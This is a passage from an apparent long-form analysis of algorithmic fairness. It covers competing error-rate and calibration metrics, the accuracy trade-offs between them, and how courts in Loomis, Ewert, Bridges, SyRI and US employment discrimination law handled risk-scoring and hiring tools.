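Sharad Goel, one of the same researchers, later co-wrote *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which makes the stronger claim that common fairness requirements can harm people in every group, including the groups they are meant to protect. Its main example is screening for diabetes. The paper assumes that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5 per cent and does more harm than good below that, because of drawbacks such as time off work.

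With a single cut-off at 1.5 per cent risk, the tool would miss 1.7 per cent of white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients who have it. Doctors could make both rates 0.7 per cent by screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9 per cent and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5 per cent. But they would then screen some white patients who would be better off without screening and fail to screen some Asian patients who needed it.

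This argument is convincing for diabetes because the same person receives both the benefit and the harm. But in bail decisions, detention harms the defendant and is supposed to benefit other people, so a higher cut-off that keeps a Black defendant out of jail does not harm that defendant for the sake of a statistic. The extra crimes still have victims, though, and some may belong to the group the county wanted to help. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

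A simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues shows a trade-off closer to a court's work. An imaginary city has $10,000 to spend on rides to the courthouse for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents with court dates. Black residents live farther away on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the city spends the money to get as many people to court as possible, about 730 more people appear and roughly 30 per cent of the rides go to Black residents. If half the rides must go to Black residents, about 710 more people appear. The researchers say that neither choice is "correct". A city could reasonably accept 20 fewer appearances for a more even split, or decide that 20 more people at risk of arrest is too many.

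### Which differences are unfair?

Philosophers and legal scholars have tried to settle the dispute by asking how each metric relates to fairness. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns how to treat him. If "high risk" means different things for Black and white defendants, the judge doesn't know how much confidence to have in the label, but even if it means the same thing, she still has to decide how to treat the defendant.

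Hellman therefore looks at the ratio between the two kinds of mistake. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. That could mean someone worried more about jailing innocent white people than innocent Black people. But the ratio also depends on the base rate. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, although the tool's flags are equally reliable in both. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The cause might be biased data, or a tool that adds to an earlier injustice.

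According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long suggests that the same mistake can also harm some groups more than others. For instance, excessive bail may do more damage to someone from a disadvantaged group. He argues that fairness can then require different thresholds, so even a county that cared equally about everyone might not want equal error rates.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. To argue this, he imagines people in two rooms, each given a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm that predicts whose coin will land heads.

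In a simpler version with different numbers, ten people in room A have coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time, and ten have coins that land heads 10 per cent of the time. In room B, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. Each room should get ten heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm reads each coin's true bias and predicts heads if it is above one half. In room A, it should wrongly predict heads for one of the ten people who get tails, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In room B, it should do so for four of the ten, a rate of 40 per cent. Nobody could make a better prediction, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. Hedden thinks such an algorithm is plainly fair, so unequal error rates can't be enough to make an algorithm unfair.

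Hedden's argument covers predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and he accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of bias. Real tools also lack the coin reader's access to each person's exact chance. According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's example doesn't carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and some of the criteria he rejects might be necessary for those systems.

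Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a malicious official could use even calibrated scores to discriminate. Suppose 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30 per cent. He uses Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20 per cent. Every score is accurate on average, yet he detains only Black defendants. Hedden could accept this example, since he says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness. But a vendor who shows a court a calibration chart hasn't ruled out discrimination.

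According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups and only a perfect tool can be calibrated for all of them. A given COMPAS score might correspond to the same reoffending rate for Black and white defendants but a different rate for young Black women, so someone has to decide which groups the tool should be calibrated for.

It is also unclear whether people expect calibration in decisions made without algorithms. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and he sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, Loi and Heitz (2022) describe one case in which violating calibration is unfair and another in which it isn't.

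In *Just Machines*, Castro thinks both metrics measure the wrong thing. They show whether someone has applied a rule equally, but not whether the rule itself is fair. In one of his examples, officials offer free anger management counselling to defendants whom a tool flags as being at high risk of violence. More men than women commit violent offences, so the tool wrongly flags more men. These errors seem harmless, because a man who doesn't need counselling can turn it down.

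Castro criticises calibration by imagining a tool that corrects its scores for biased policing. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, people offended equally often but police arrested twice as many in one. A tool that gave everyone a 20 per cent chance of offending would be right about offending. A validation study using arrests would find it badly calibrated, because people with the same score would be arrested at a rate of 10 per cent in one neighbourhood and 5 per cent in the other. Whether the metrics conflict here also depends on the target, since the base rates differ for arrests but not for offences. ProPublica's data can't show how much of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing.

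Hellman, Hedden and Castro disagree about what fairness is, but all three accept that unequal error rates can be a reason to investigate, though not proof of unfairness. If a tool's error rates differed, a court that took the same view would ask what caused the difference rather than rule against the tool on that basis alone. This would mean examining the tool's target, its data and how its score is used.

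### Does fairness always reduce accuracy?

The common assumption that a fairer tool must be less accurate is true in one narrow sense. If a developer has already found the rule that does best on some measure, any new requirement that excludes it leaves her with a rule that does worse on that measure. The estimates for Broward County measure this kind of loss.

However, developers rarely start from the best possible rule. The model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained ranked defendants slightly better than the COMPAS score for violent crime did, scoring 0.75 against 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A county using COMPAS might improve both accuracy and fairness by replacing it. The tradeoff also depends on how accuracy is measured. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a health model to predict illness instead of cost, it selected more Black patients and was worse at finding expensive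 patients but better at finding ill ones.

A fairness rule can reduce accuracy and also make outcomes less fair. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared diabetes models that included race and ethnicity with models that left them out. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. As a result, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 per cent of white patients would get one they were better off without.

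Hellman recommends using race in a similar way in criminal justice, to decide which other facts a tool should count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. She argues that the law restricts this less than many developers assume. But adding race does not always improve accuracy, and it did not in the Broward County model.

Better prediction narrows the gap in error rates. Suppose that in the example with groups A and B, 90 per cent of flags were correct and the tool flagged 90 per cent of the people who had the outcome. It would wrongly flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, so the false positive rates would fall from 40 and 10 per cent to 10 and 2.5 per cent. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 7.5, but a person without the outcome would still be four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. No bail tool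 discussed so far comes close to that accuracy.

### Taking the weights from the law

If experts can't agree on a metric, developers might look to the law for one. Many of them use the "four-fifths rule", which treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the rule isn't a legal test for establishing discrimination and that it can flag harmless practices while missing harmful ones.

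The diabetes figures show how crude the test is. The 1.5 per cent cut-off would select 76 per cent of white patients and 93 per cent of Asian patients for screening. The lower rate is 82 per cent of the higher one, so the tool passes. But if an analyst compares the rates of patients not selected, which are 7 per cent for Asian patients and 24 per cent for white patients, the lower rate is only 29 per cent of the higher one, and the same tool fails.

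Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020), in *Legally grounded fairness objectives*, propose a more ambitious method. They would give each metric a weight based on the damages that a court might award. A developer would ask lawyers how likely a court is to prefer each metric, and how much it would award to someone whom the preferred metric would have classified differently. The developer would then choose the cut-offs that make this total as small as possible:

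Expected damages = Σₘ P(m) × Σₓ C(ŷ, yₘ)

P(m) is the probability that the court prefers metric m. C is the cost of giving person x the decision ŷ instead of yₘ, the decision metric m would have produced. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a court would prefer equal false positive rates, and the tool flags a man whom that metric would have spared. If he would be awarded $10,000, his case adds $7,000 to the total.

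The researchers tested the method on the COMPAS data using their own model. It cut the gap in false positive rates between groups from 16.2 to 3.3 percentage points and the gap in the share of people flagged from 23.6 to 2.9 points. But the gap in the share of correct flags grew from 6.2 to 15.4 points, and accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.7 per cent. The researchers used placeholder costs, not real awards, so the test shows that the calculation works but not what the law would favour.

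The proposal makes the weights explicit, so a judge or legislator could dispute them. But while a person wrongly flagged might be able to sue, someone injured by a defendant the tool missed might have no claim that these damages would capture. The method also sets a different cut-off for each racial group, which the law may forbid.

Holden-Sim and colleagues acknowledge that most legal systems make little explicit use of formal fairness measures. A lawyer asked for P(m) would therefore have few rulings to rely on. To write better rulings, judges would have to say which errors matter under a particular statute and how much. They would need to understand the metrics to do that.

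## Do courts treat algorithms as objective, and what follows when they do?

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide how a sentencing judge may use a COMPAS score, although the lawyers could tell the justices little about how the software had produced it. The justices attached several warnings to the score and didn't call it objective. But they treated some of the software designers' choices as questions of accuracy, though those choices also involved values.

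### The sentence and the appeal

In February 2013, someone fired a gun from a moving car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car and charged him with five crimes. He said he had driven it only later that night, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but "read them in", which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

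The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The report also carried a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

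Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that a judge who sees a COMPAS score doesn't know how the software compares the defendant with other people, or even whether those people come from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), pointed out in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* that the State called no witnesses. Judge Horne denied the request and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

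On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. The company's secrecy prevented him from checking the accuracy of information used to sentence him. The score described a group of offenders, so his sentence wasn't individualized. And the software took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three claims, and no justice dissented. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but the score must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also must not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, the court thought a score could help a judge tailor a sentence by adding to what she knew about the offender.

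The court also ordered that every presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

- the company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the software weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as higher risk;
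- the software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- the developers built COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

These were the concerns known in 2016, and the court told officials to update the list as research progressed.

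The limits on using the score are harder to apply than they look. A judge may use it to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. If she concludes that he can't, she will usually send him to prison, a decision the score isn't supposed to determine. Horne had the original warning and still gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for refusing probation. The court found no violation because it accepted that his other reasons were enough.

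### Two accounts of how gender entered the score

The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that the software treated being male as a risk factor. The State's lawyers denied this in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), saying that the assessment compared men's results only with other men's and women's only with other women's, a practice known as norming. The court acknowledged that the company's secrecy had caused the disagreement, but it didn't find out who was right. It held that COMPAS's use of gender "promotes accuracy" and so benefits the justice system, including defendants.

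The two accounts imply opposite effects of gender on Loomis's score. His gender raised the score if COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, but lowered it if COMPAS compared him only with other men, who reoffend more often than women. Schimel and Remington themselves argued that it lowered his score.

"Accuracy" also means something different in each account. Schimel and Remington compared norming to measuring height. A six-foot man looks slightly tall among men and very tall in a mixed group. But his height is the same in both groups, and only his rank changes.

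COMPAS scores are ranks too. A score of 7 puts a person in the seventh tenth of a comparison group, counting up from the lowest risk. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. Their risk is higher than that of 45 out of 100 men and 85 out of 100 women in the comparison group.

| Comparison group | The man's score | The woman's score |
|---|---|---|
| Own sex only | 5 | 9 |
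| Men and women together | 7 | 7 |

All four scores are accurate as ranks. Comparing people with their own sex lowers the man's score and raises the woman's, although they are equally likely to reoffend. A judge who read the woman's 9 as a direct measure of risk would overestimate how likely she is to reoffend.

Someone therefore has to decide whether a judge should see how likely a man is to reoffend or how he compares with other men, and more data can't settle that. Wisconsin law bears on the decision, because the same court had ruled in 2010 that due process forbids judges to sentence people on the basis of gender. By treating the choice as a question of accuracy, the justices avoided asking who had made it and whether that person had the authority to do so.

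An accurate generalisation can also be unlawful. Oklahoma once allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the rule with statistics about young men's drinking and driving. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Loomis cited the case, but the Wisconsin justices noted that he had claimed a violation of due process, not equal protection.

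### The findings on race

The court also reported ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and the company's objection. In a footnote, the justices said they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of this and other research.

The judges had good reason to be careful with ProPublica's findings. ProPublica published its analysis on 23 May 2016, after the lawyers argued the case on 5 April and before the court ruled on 13 July. Neither side's brief could have discussed the findings, and no expert had testified about them. Rosenberg had also told the court that possible racial discrimination was not an issue in the appeal.

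The court's warning is still hard to use because it merges several different complaints. ProPublica's complaint was about error rates, while other research cited in the opinion found that COMPAS predicted reoffending less well for Black offenders than for white ones. The warning refers only to whether the scores "disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk", which could happen simply because the groups have different base rates.

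Each complaint calls for a different response. If a tool predicts less well for Black defendants, a judge should trust their scores less, whether the scores are high or low. If it overstates their risk, she should treat a high score as somewhat lower. If Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often but the false positive rates differ, lowering a Black defendant's score would make the prediction worse, although a judge might still think fairness requires it. The court didn't tell sentencing judges that it was leaving them to choose between these responses.

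*State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the related criticism that the warning doesn't name the studies or indicate how strong they are, so a judge can't tell how far to discount a score.

### The same copy of the report

Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). In that case a judge sentenced a man to death, relying partly on a report's confidential section, which the defence never saw. A Wisconsin court later applied the same principle to lesser sentences, reasoning that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct mistakes in a report about him.

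The Supreme Court of Wisconsin saw an important difference in that Horne and Loomis had "access to the same copy of the risk assessment". Loomis could also check the report's 21 questions and answers about his past, including that police had arrested him 12 times.

The judge knew as little as Loomis did about how the score was calculated, which answers a complaint about unequal access but not his complaint about accuracy. Loomis could dispute that he had 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out how many points they added to his score or argue that the software gave them too much weight. The court treated the answers as the information and the formula as a neutral way of processing them, which left defendants unable to challenge the designers' choices.

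Schimel and Remington had two better replies. The first was that researchers can validate the software without the formula. That is correct, but nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such a study wouldn't reveal how the software used gender. The second was that courts already accept psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness, even though a defendant can't know exactly how much weight a psychiatrist gave each fact. However, a lawyer can call a psychiatrist as a witness and ask how they weighed the facts.

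### What the justices said they didn't know

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority opinion but wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Northpointe, the company behind the software, had offered to file a brief about its history and accuracy. The court refused over her dissent, without giving a reason, and then cited the company's publications in its opinion. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She accepted that Northpointe had a financial interest in the outcome but thought the justices could have taken that into account.

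The arguments on both sides support her account. Thompson, who had training in COMPAS, testified that the scales for general and violent reoffending used only criminal history, current age and age at first offence. Schimel and Remington said this was wrong and listed other factors, including drug involvement and problems with work or education. But their own brief cited tests of internal consistency to show that COMPAS was valid for different groups. Those tests only measure whether the questions in a scale agree with each other, and a scale can pass them and still make many more mistakes about one group than another.

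Northpointe's brief might not have helped much, because the company regarded its method as a trade secret. But the company could have explained, without revealing any weights, whether COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor or only as a basis for comparison.

Abrahamson also wanted trial judges who consider a risk score to explain on the record how relevant the tool is to the sentence and what its strengths and weaknesses are. She recognised that trial courts are busy and have few resources, but argued that judges must already explain how they exercise their discretion. Her rule would have given appeal courts an explanation to review. It would also have required every trial judge to do what the state's highest court had just found too difficult, with less time and usually without an expert.

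In State v. Loomis, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, because the majority had sometimes used the two words interchangeably. Her distinction fits the case awkwardly, since the state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington, had conceded that Judge Horne relied on COMPAS and argued that he was entitled to do so.

### The case for the majority

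The majority can defend the result without defending everything it wrote about accuracy. Horne had said that the score made no difference to the sentence. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have objected to the same sentence if Horne hadn't mentioned COMPAS. Under Wisconsin law, Loomis also had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Horne had actually relied on Loomis's gender, which Horne had never mentioned.

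The court also had to consider what judges would do without a score. It noted that officials across the criminal justice system often decide on treatment and supervision by intuition or habit, "without consideration of tested facts of any kind". Banning COMPAS would have left those habits in place. Wisconsin's rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so Loomis couldn't demand that the software meet the trial standard for expert evidence.

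These are strong reasons to uphold one man's sentence, but weaker support for a rule that covers every later defendant. Horne's statement that he would have passed the same sentence anyway is hard to test, and he made it almost 17 months after the sentencing. The court could have upheld the sentence for his reasons and left the gender question open. Instead, it decided that COMPAS's use of gender promotes accuracy, and other judges could then cite that conclusion without knowing any more about the software than the court did.

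### Whether anyone had checked

In Canada, government lawyers argued that risk assessment tools are objective, and the argument hurt their case. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) depended on a statute that requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible.

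The government said this meant only that staff must record information correctly. It also said the tools were valuable because their results were objective and so reduced the bias in clinicians' personal judgements. The court replied that if the tools were useful because scientists could validate them, the prison service had all the more reason to make sure they were validated. The government then argued that an actuarial score can't be "accurate" or "inaccurate" and can only predict more or less well. The court said that in that case, the service had to take steps to ensure it relied on scores that predict well.

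The experts disagreed about whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought cultural differences probably affected the results to some degree, but he couldn't say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help.

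Ewert therefore couldn't show that his scores were wrong, and the Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against him for that reason. The Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. Under the statute, the question was whether the prison service had taken reasonable steps. It had known about the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools. To keep using them, it would have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop.

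Similar gaps in validation research led to a warning in Wisconsin and to a finding of unlawful conduct in Canada. The difference came largely from the statute Ewert relied on. He lost on his constitutional arguments, which were closer to Loomis's, because he had no evidence that the tools actually overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Two of the nine judges would have rejected his statutory claim as well, because they thought Parliament had been concerned with accurate records, not with research into psychological tests.

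The majority recognised a value judgement in the government's position. It said that the people who run the prison system must stop assuming that treating all offenders the same way is fair. The judges based this on another part of the statute, which requires the prison service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. Parliament had therefore already told the service not to assume that using one test for everyone is neutral.

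### Whether the statistics answered the question

British judges faced a similar gap in knowledge when Edward Bridges challenged a police trial of live facial recognition in South Wales. The software compared faces from a camera with a watchlist and deleted the images that didn't match, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). British equality law requires public authorities to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that the police had not done enough to find out how the trial might affect them.

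The lower court had ruled for the police partly because nobody had shown the software was biased. The appeal judges said this put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make authorities look for problems they might otherwise miss.

The lower court had also relied on figures from a police officer, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false, and found no sign of bias. White people accounted for 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones. The appeal judges saw that these were the wrong statistics, because Edgell knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past the camera without setting one off. The system had deleted those images.

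About 205 of the false alerts were for white people and 3 were for others. A rough calculation shows why the missing people matter. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people who weren't on the watchlist.

| White share of the crowd | White people wrongly matched | Other people wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 205 of 99,000 (0.21%) | 3 of 1,000 (0.30%) |
| 90% | 205 of 90,000 (0.23%) | 3 of 10,000 (0.03%) |

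The same alerts could mean that the software wrongly matched people who weren't white almost one and a half times as often as white people, or less than a seventh as often. With only three such alerts, even a correct count of the crowd would leave a lot of doubt. The figures for men and women didn't clearly support Edgell's conclusion either, since 66 per cent of the alerts for men were false, compared with 82 per cent of those for women. Several of the false alerts for women came from two faces on the watchlist with very generic features.

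To find the flaw, the judges needed to see that a false positive rate has to include the people whom the system correctly ignored, which the lower court had missed. This took a modest amount of statistics and no knowledge of how the software recognised faces.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that nobody could rule out bias in the software without studying its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier's group of companies, said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal said it wasn't its role to resolve this more technical dispute. But the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, either directly or through independent tests, that the software was free of unacceptable bias, and they couldn't pass that duty on to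 a supplier.

The police had also pointed out that no officer would stop anyone until two people had reviewed the match. The judges answered that people misidentify faces too, and that checking each match doesn't show whether the software is biased.

According to Tomlinson (2020), the court in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* also ruled for Bridges because the use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", as the right to private life requires, and because the police had failed to carry out a proper data protection assessment. The equality ruling is limited because the duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision. Once the authority has properly considered the likely effects, it can decide how much weight to give them. A police force could in principle discover a bias, consider it carefully and go ahead, although it might then face a separate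 discrimination claim.

### Who loses when the model stays secret

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from different public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups challenged the legislation behind it, describing SyRI as deep learning that trawled through large amounts of personal data. The government said that it used a simple decision tree to look for discrepancies between existing records. In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the District Court of The Hague wrote that it couldn't check this description because the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. The government had kept them secret so that people couldn't change their behaviour to avoid detection.

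The judges in The Hague were in much the same position as the justices in Wisconsin, who had two conflicting accounts of COMPAS and could not test either. The Hague court held the uncertainty against the government. It accepted that fighting fraud justified interfering with private life, and it assumed that SyRI wasn't using deep learning at the time. But the legislation allowed such methods, and it didn't require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. The court found the system "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and ruled that the legislation had no binding effect, according to the Dutch judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

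The government had stressed that officials couldn't penalise anyone based on a SyRI report alone. Wisconsin's justices had found a similar limit reassuring. But the Dutch judges thought a report still had a significant effect on a person's private life, because officials could keep it for two years and share it with the police on request.

European privacy law explains part of the contrast, because it required the Dutch government to justify its interference with private life. The Houston teachers' case is closer to *Loomis* because both concerned the American guarantee of due process. The teachers knew their ratings, just as Loomis knew his scores, but the federal judge let their procedural claim go ahead because they couldn't check how the vendor had calculated the ratings. He rejected their claim that the school district had no sensible reason to use the secret formula. Under his ruling,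 a district could have such a reason and still owe teachers a way to challenge the result.

The two American cases differ in that Houston dismissed teachers because of their ratings, whereas Horne gave other reasons for Loomis's sentence. An American court might therefore accept a secret score as one factor among several but not as the main reason for a decision. A judge can apply that distinction by looking at how an official used the score, without examining the tool's design.

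### Misunderstanding or legal limits?

The judges who ruled against public bodies didn't necessarily understand the technology better than those in Wisconsin. The Dutch judges never saw the risk model, and the British judges declined to decide which expert was right. The courts differed most clearly in what they asked and which side was disadvantaged when nobody knew the answer.

| Case | What the court asked | Who bore the uncertainty | Result |
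|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Did the use of the score make the sentence unlawful? | The defendant | The sentence stood |
| *Ewert* | Had the prison service taken reasonable steps to check its tools? | The prison service | The court declared that it had broken the statute |
| *Bridges* | Had the police tried to find out whether the software was biased? | The police | The police had breached their equality duty |
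| SyRI | Did the law contain enough safeguards to justify the intrusion? | The government | The legislation lost its binding effect |
| Houston teachers | Could the teachers check their ratings? | The school district | The procedural claim could go to trial, and the district settled |

A statute that requires an agency to investigate its own tools can achieve a lot even if judges never learn how the tools work. Such a statute in Wisconsin might have helped Loomis more than a better explanation of COMPAS. This is a problem for the strongest version of the argument that judges must understand design choices.

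Legal limits that no amount of statistical training would have removed also explain much of what the Wisconsin court left undone. It didn't rule on racial bias because Loomis hadn't raised it, and it set *Craig v. Boren* aside because he hadn't claimed a denial of equal protection. Its answer on secrecy followed from precedents about defendants who couldn't see information the judge had seen.

The passage on gender is different, because no rule of pleading required the court to find that using gender made the software more accurate. The justices could have asked the Department of Corrections which group it had compared Loomis with, and what a score of 8 meant for a man and for a woman. The answers might not have changed his sentence, since he still had to prove that Horne relied on his gender. But they would have shown that "accuracy" could refer to either of two comparisons, and that someone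 other than the court had chosen between them.

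## Can discrimination law question the design of a purchased tool?

Unlike Eric Loomis, who had no rule entitling him to ask how else COMPAS might have been designed, rejected job applicants in the United States can raise that question about hiring software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, lets them bring disparate impact claims without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, and they can win by pointing to a better alternative. But most employers buy their hiring software and can argue that they had no power to change it.

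### The three steps of a claim

A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps. The applicant first identifies a practice and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

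The first step is to identify the practice being challenged. Suppose hiring software grades applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and an employer interviews only those graded strong. Out of 100 men and 100 women, the software grades 30 men and 15 women as strong, and another 30 men and 39 women as good. Women therefore get interviews half as often as men. If the employer also interviewed the good applicants, it would interview 60 men and 54 women. Much of the disparity therefore comes from a cut-off that the employer set itself, and an applicant who challenged only the grading might miss that cause.

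The second step depends on the target variable, because a tool is job-related only if the outcome it predicts matters to the job. Courts generally require little here, according to Selbst and colleagues, and a tool sold as the best available predictor of job performance will usually meet the requirement. The third step raises questions about design most directly, because another target, cut-off or set of inputs might have served the employer just as well.

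Age claims are weaker when they rely on alternatives the employer could have used. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer rely on a reasonable factor other than age, and the Supreme Court explained in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the employer does not have to consider alternatives to do so.

### The off-the-shelf defence

An employer that bought its software can say it chose the most accurate tool on the market. If a court treats that tool as a finished object, the applicant can't argue that the employer should have changed the model. She has to find a competing product that predicts as well with less disparity. Selbst and colleagues expect her to fail. Few vendors sell tools for any one use, and they seldom publish audits, so even a careful buyer couldn't tell which product discriminates less.

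They test the defence with an imaginary vendor, HireZone, which sells two products called "Los Angeles" and "Salt Lake City". A Los Angeles startup buys the Salt Lake City version because it is cheaper and "basically the same thing". A court would want evidence of the similarity, perhaps from an expert. If HireZone instead sells the Salt Lake City model simply as a hiring algorithm, the purchase looks sensible, although the startup is using the same model on the same applicants. As with the tumour software, changing only the description changes who appears responsible, here for checking whether the tool suits the local population.

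Selbst and colleagues conclude that a court could require the employer to prove that a product which ignores local demographics is properly defined. They draw on the employment law scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that employers should have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that a model isn't overly discriminatory, because models may rely on spurious correlations. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would go further and reject a correlation if its only explanation is its link to a protected group.

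The defence still deserves serious consideration. Most employers can't build or train a model, and they are under growing pressure to buy one. A firm that has hired 40 people in five years has too few records to retrain the software or measure its disparities reliably. The buyer's mistake is also unusually easy to see in the HireZone example, because the startup can tell from the second product's name that location matters. A buyer offered only one product may not get that hint.

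However, buyers have never been able to rely entirely on the fact that someone else designed a test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, the employer used two commercial aptitude tests. It lost at the second step because it hadn't shown that the tests measured the ability to do the jobs. An employer using a model trained on the records of successful employees is much more likely to pass that step, which leaves the whole dispute to the third, where the applicant bears the burden.

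An employer that helps a vendor develop the software can't use the defence in the same way, because it took part in the choices. Selbst and colleagues compare this with a rule in products liability, under which a company that supplies a sound component usually isn't liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. Applied to hiring, such a rule would give an employer that works with the vendor to reduce bias more responsibility than one that asks no questions. Requiring every buyer to justify its choice would reduce the incentive to stay uninvolved.

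### When several models are equally accurate

The applicant's position improves if the vendor could have built a different model without losing accuracy, which is often possible. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas discuss this possibility, which they call model multiplicity, in *Model Multiplicity* (2022).

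Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured the effect in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using ProPublica's COMPAS data. A model 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models the developer picked.

Such differences can change how a tool treats whole groups. In the invented example below, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each would do the job well.

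| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50 | 40 |
| Women selected | 30 | 40 |
| Selected applicants who would do well | 66 | 66 |
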